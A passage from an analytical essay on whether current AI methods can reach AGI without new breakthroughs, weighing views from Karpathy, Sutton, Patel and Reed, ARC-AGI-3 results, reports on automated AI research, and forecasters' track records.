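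Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He named continual learning, computer use and the handling of images and sound among the weaknesses to work through. He did not say how many breakthroughs this would take, and the decade's work could consist of many ordinary improvements. A year later he sounded more impressed. In a post covered by Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he estimated that a few thousand people have systems that do in weeks what took experts years, and described their experience as "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He wrote there about the speed of progress and the difficulty of checking so much output, and neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier list of weaknesses.

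Richard Sutton wants the largest change. When he announced Oak Lab in July 2026, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He doesn't say how many breakthroughs are needed either, but he wants agents that learn while they run. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms do this without storing or replaying data. The lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

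Sutton thinks one obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, is nearly solved. Training a network on something new can overwrite what it already knew. According to Sequoia Capital, he considers this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which he helped develop. The method keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units so that they can learn again. That helps a network go on learning, which is a somewhat different problem from remembering, so he is more confident than the method's demonstrated results justify.

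Sutton has a more favourable view of systems that can test their own work. In remarks from about June 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. In his account, pure text generators lack the evaluation step. He counts AlphaProof and Claude Code among the systems already capable of true discovery, because a proof checker or a test run shows which attempts worked.

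### The case that present methods are enough

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is a strong enough foundation for agents that learn from experience. Judging by his remarks of July 2026, Sutton seems to have changed his mind. The essay and the remarks can be partly reconciled, since "suitable algorithms" might include some that nobody has written yet. But a thorough reworking of deep learning goes well beyond choosing among known algorithms, and if Sutton now thinks such a reworking is necessary, the essay gives much less support to the fifth premise.

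Patel himself makes a more practical argument, that inefficient training may be affordable because developers pay for it only once. A person who had to read all the code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would be unemployable, but a model can do it once and then work in billions of sessions. The 100,000 tasks priced earlier would cost $440 million to buy and train on, or 44 cents per session across a billion sessions. For a skill that one firm uses 10,000 times, the same spending would come to $44,000 per use, so the argument is much stronger for common work than for rare or local work. Patel says software engineering is one of the jobs that regularly involve problems unlike the training data. He would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI complements their work.

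Models can also learn within a session. The LessWrong essay notes that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the manual once. It compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" and connects it to a striped animal she can already recognise. The last step is quick because most of the learning happened earlier. If more pretraining and RL keep improving this ability, slow learning during training matters little. Patel agrees that the ability has been improving, but mainly doubts that it will extend to building a company or winning an election.

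Others agree that something is missing but expect AI systems to find it. Patel describes the laboratories' plan as automating AI research and then letting the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. One of his readers called this circular, because it asks systems that can't learn like people to discover how people learn. The plan isn't strictly circular, because a slow learner can find a better learning algorithm if it can propose many and test each one with little compute, and sample efficiency on a fixed set of tasks is easy to score. If the plan worked, the fifth premise would be false as stated, because a breakthrough would have been required, but developers would still have succeeded by merely continuing to scale.

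People could also find the same method at any time. Another reader of the LessWrong essay noted that developers quickly adopt ideas that work, citing how RL with checkable rewards became central to every leading model within 2025. He expects much larger models alone to reach AGI, even without better sample efficiency, but thinks this AGI would be slow to learn deep skills.

### Practice in the real world

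Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks both sides pay too much attention to algorithms, because a better algorithm doesn't help when there is no data to learn from. He argues that people need practice to become good at most things, and that AI companies have no record of anyone doing most of them. The internet has plenty of advice on raising money for a start-up, but no step-by-step record of the work like the one GitHub has for programming. Training on that advice is like teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games.

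Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve this, because customers and voters reveal what they want only by choosing, and no simulator can contain preferences that nobody has yet expressed. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game. He plans for weeks, but his plans are useless about five minutes in because the other players do things he hadn't imagined. Automatic scores can mislead even in programming. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automated graders accept.

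His answer on continual learning is easier to dispute. He says researchers shut in a data centre could not tell a good continual learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. They could, though, test algorithms on thousands of games, old scientific datasets and software projects with known histories. An algorithm that learned all of these quickly might fail in politics, but it would be a reasonable candidate to try there.

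Reed is right that data has to exist before anyone can learn from it. Once systems are at work in the world, though, the algorithm determines how much practice they need. Suppose it takes five years to find out whether a new company succeeds. An AI that needed the results of 100,000 companies to learn to run one would be far too slow and expensive to train, but if it needed only ten, an investor could pay for them. Reed's argument therefore implies that sample efficiency matters more after deployment, and that no algorithm can remove the wait for results.

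### ARC-AGI-3

A test of how well models learn something new without practice would help to decide between these views. The closest existing test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. According to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March. The foundation reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

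That is a very large gain in six months in the ability that sceptics said was missing, and no laboratory has announced a fundamentally new learning method that would account for it. Anyone who held in March that present methods could not produce a model that learns unfamiliar games within a session has to explain Astra's result. The companies don't publish enough about their training to rule out an unannounced method or many hours of practice on similar games. If Astra had practised on similar games, its result would still support Barnett and colleagues' prediction about varied environments, but it would be weaker evidence about learning in worlds that developers had not anticipated.

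Astra's score also depended heavily on its harness. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The parameters were identical, so the extra 37 points came from how the software kept and presented earlier observations.

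Hassabis could take this as support for his view that memory is one of the missing pieces. It also suggests that ordinary engineering can supply much of that memory, at least for the length of a game. Neither score measures whether a model remembers last month's games. A small game with fixed rules also gives much quicker and clearer feedback than an election. So although the result is strong evidence against a general inability to learn from few examples, it is weak evidence about the domains Patel and Reed have in mind.

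### Automated research

To find the missing methods, AI systems need to do research as well as programming. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

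An independent test had more mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The difficulty in these cases was reaching conclusions that experts would accept, though two cases are too few to generalise from and newer models may do better.

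Given these reports, progress on known methods will probably speed up, because much of that work is building and running experiments. A search for better sample efficiency could also speed up, since candidate methods are easy to compare. Sutton's reworking of deep learning might take longer to produce results, because a new design can look worse than a mature one for years until someone tunes it.

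### What forecasts can show

People who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd says he was too cautious too. He argued in 2025 that pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

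This record is a reason to distrust confident claims that present methods are about to stall. It is less useful for predicting the last step to human-level ability, because forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about an obstacle that the benchmarks don't measure. Many forecasters still expect a long wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The report's definition of AGI requires a system to beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

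A forecaster's date also doesn't show how many breakthroughs they expect. Between January and October 2026, Hassabis shortened the wait he forecast by about two thirds without saying that the missing pieces were unnecessary after all. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a November conversation between Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even when he and his colleagues promoted replication training in 2025, they described it as a possible bridge to another paradigm, not as the last one.

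Erdil also made two predictions for 2027 that bear more directly on the fifth premise. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The Steam prediction would test generalisation well if the games included new releases the model had never practised. The laundry prediction would test sample efficiency well if the developers published how many robot-hours the training took.
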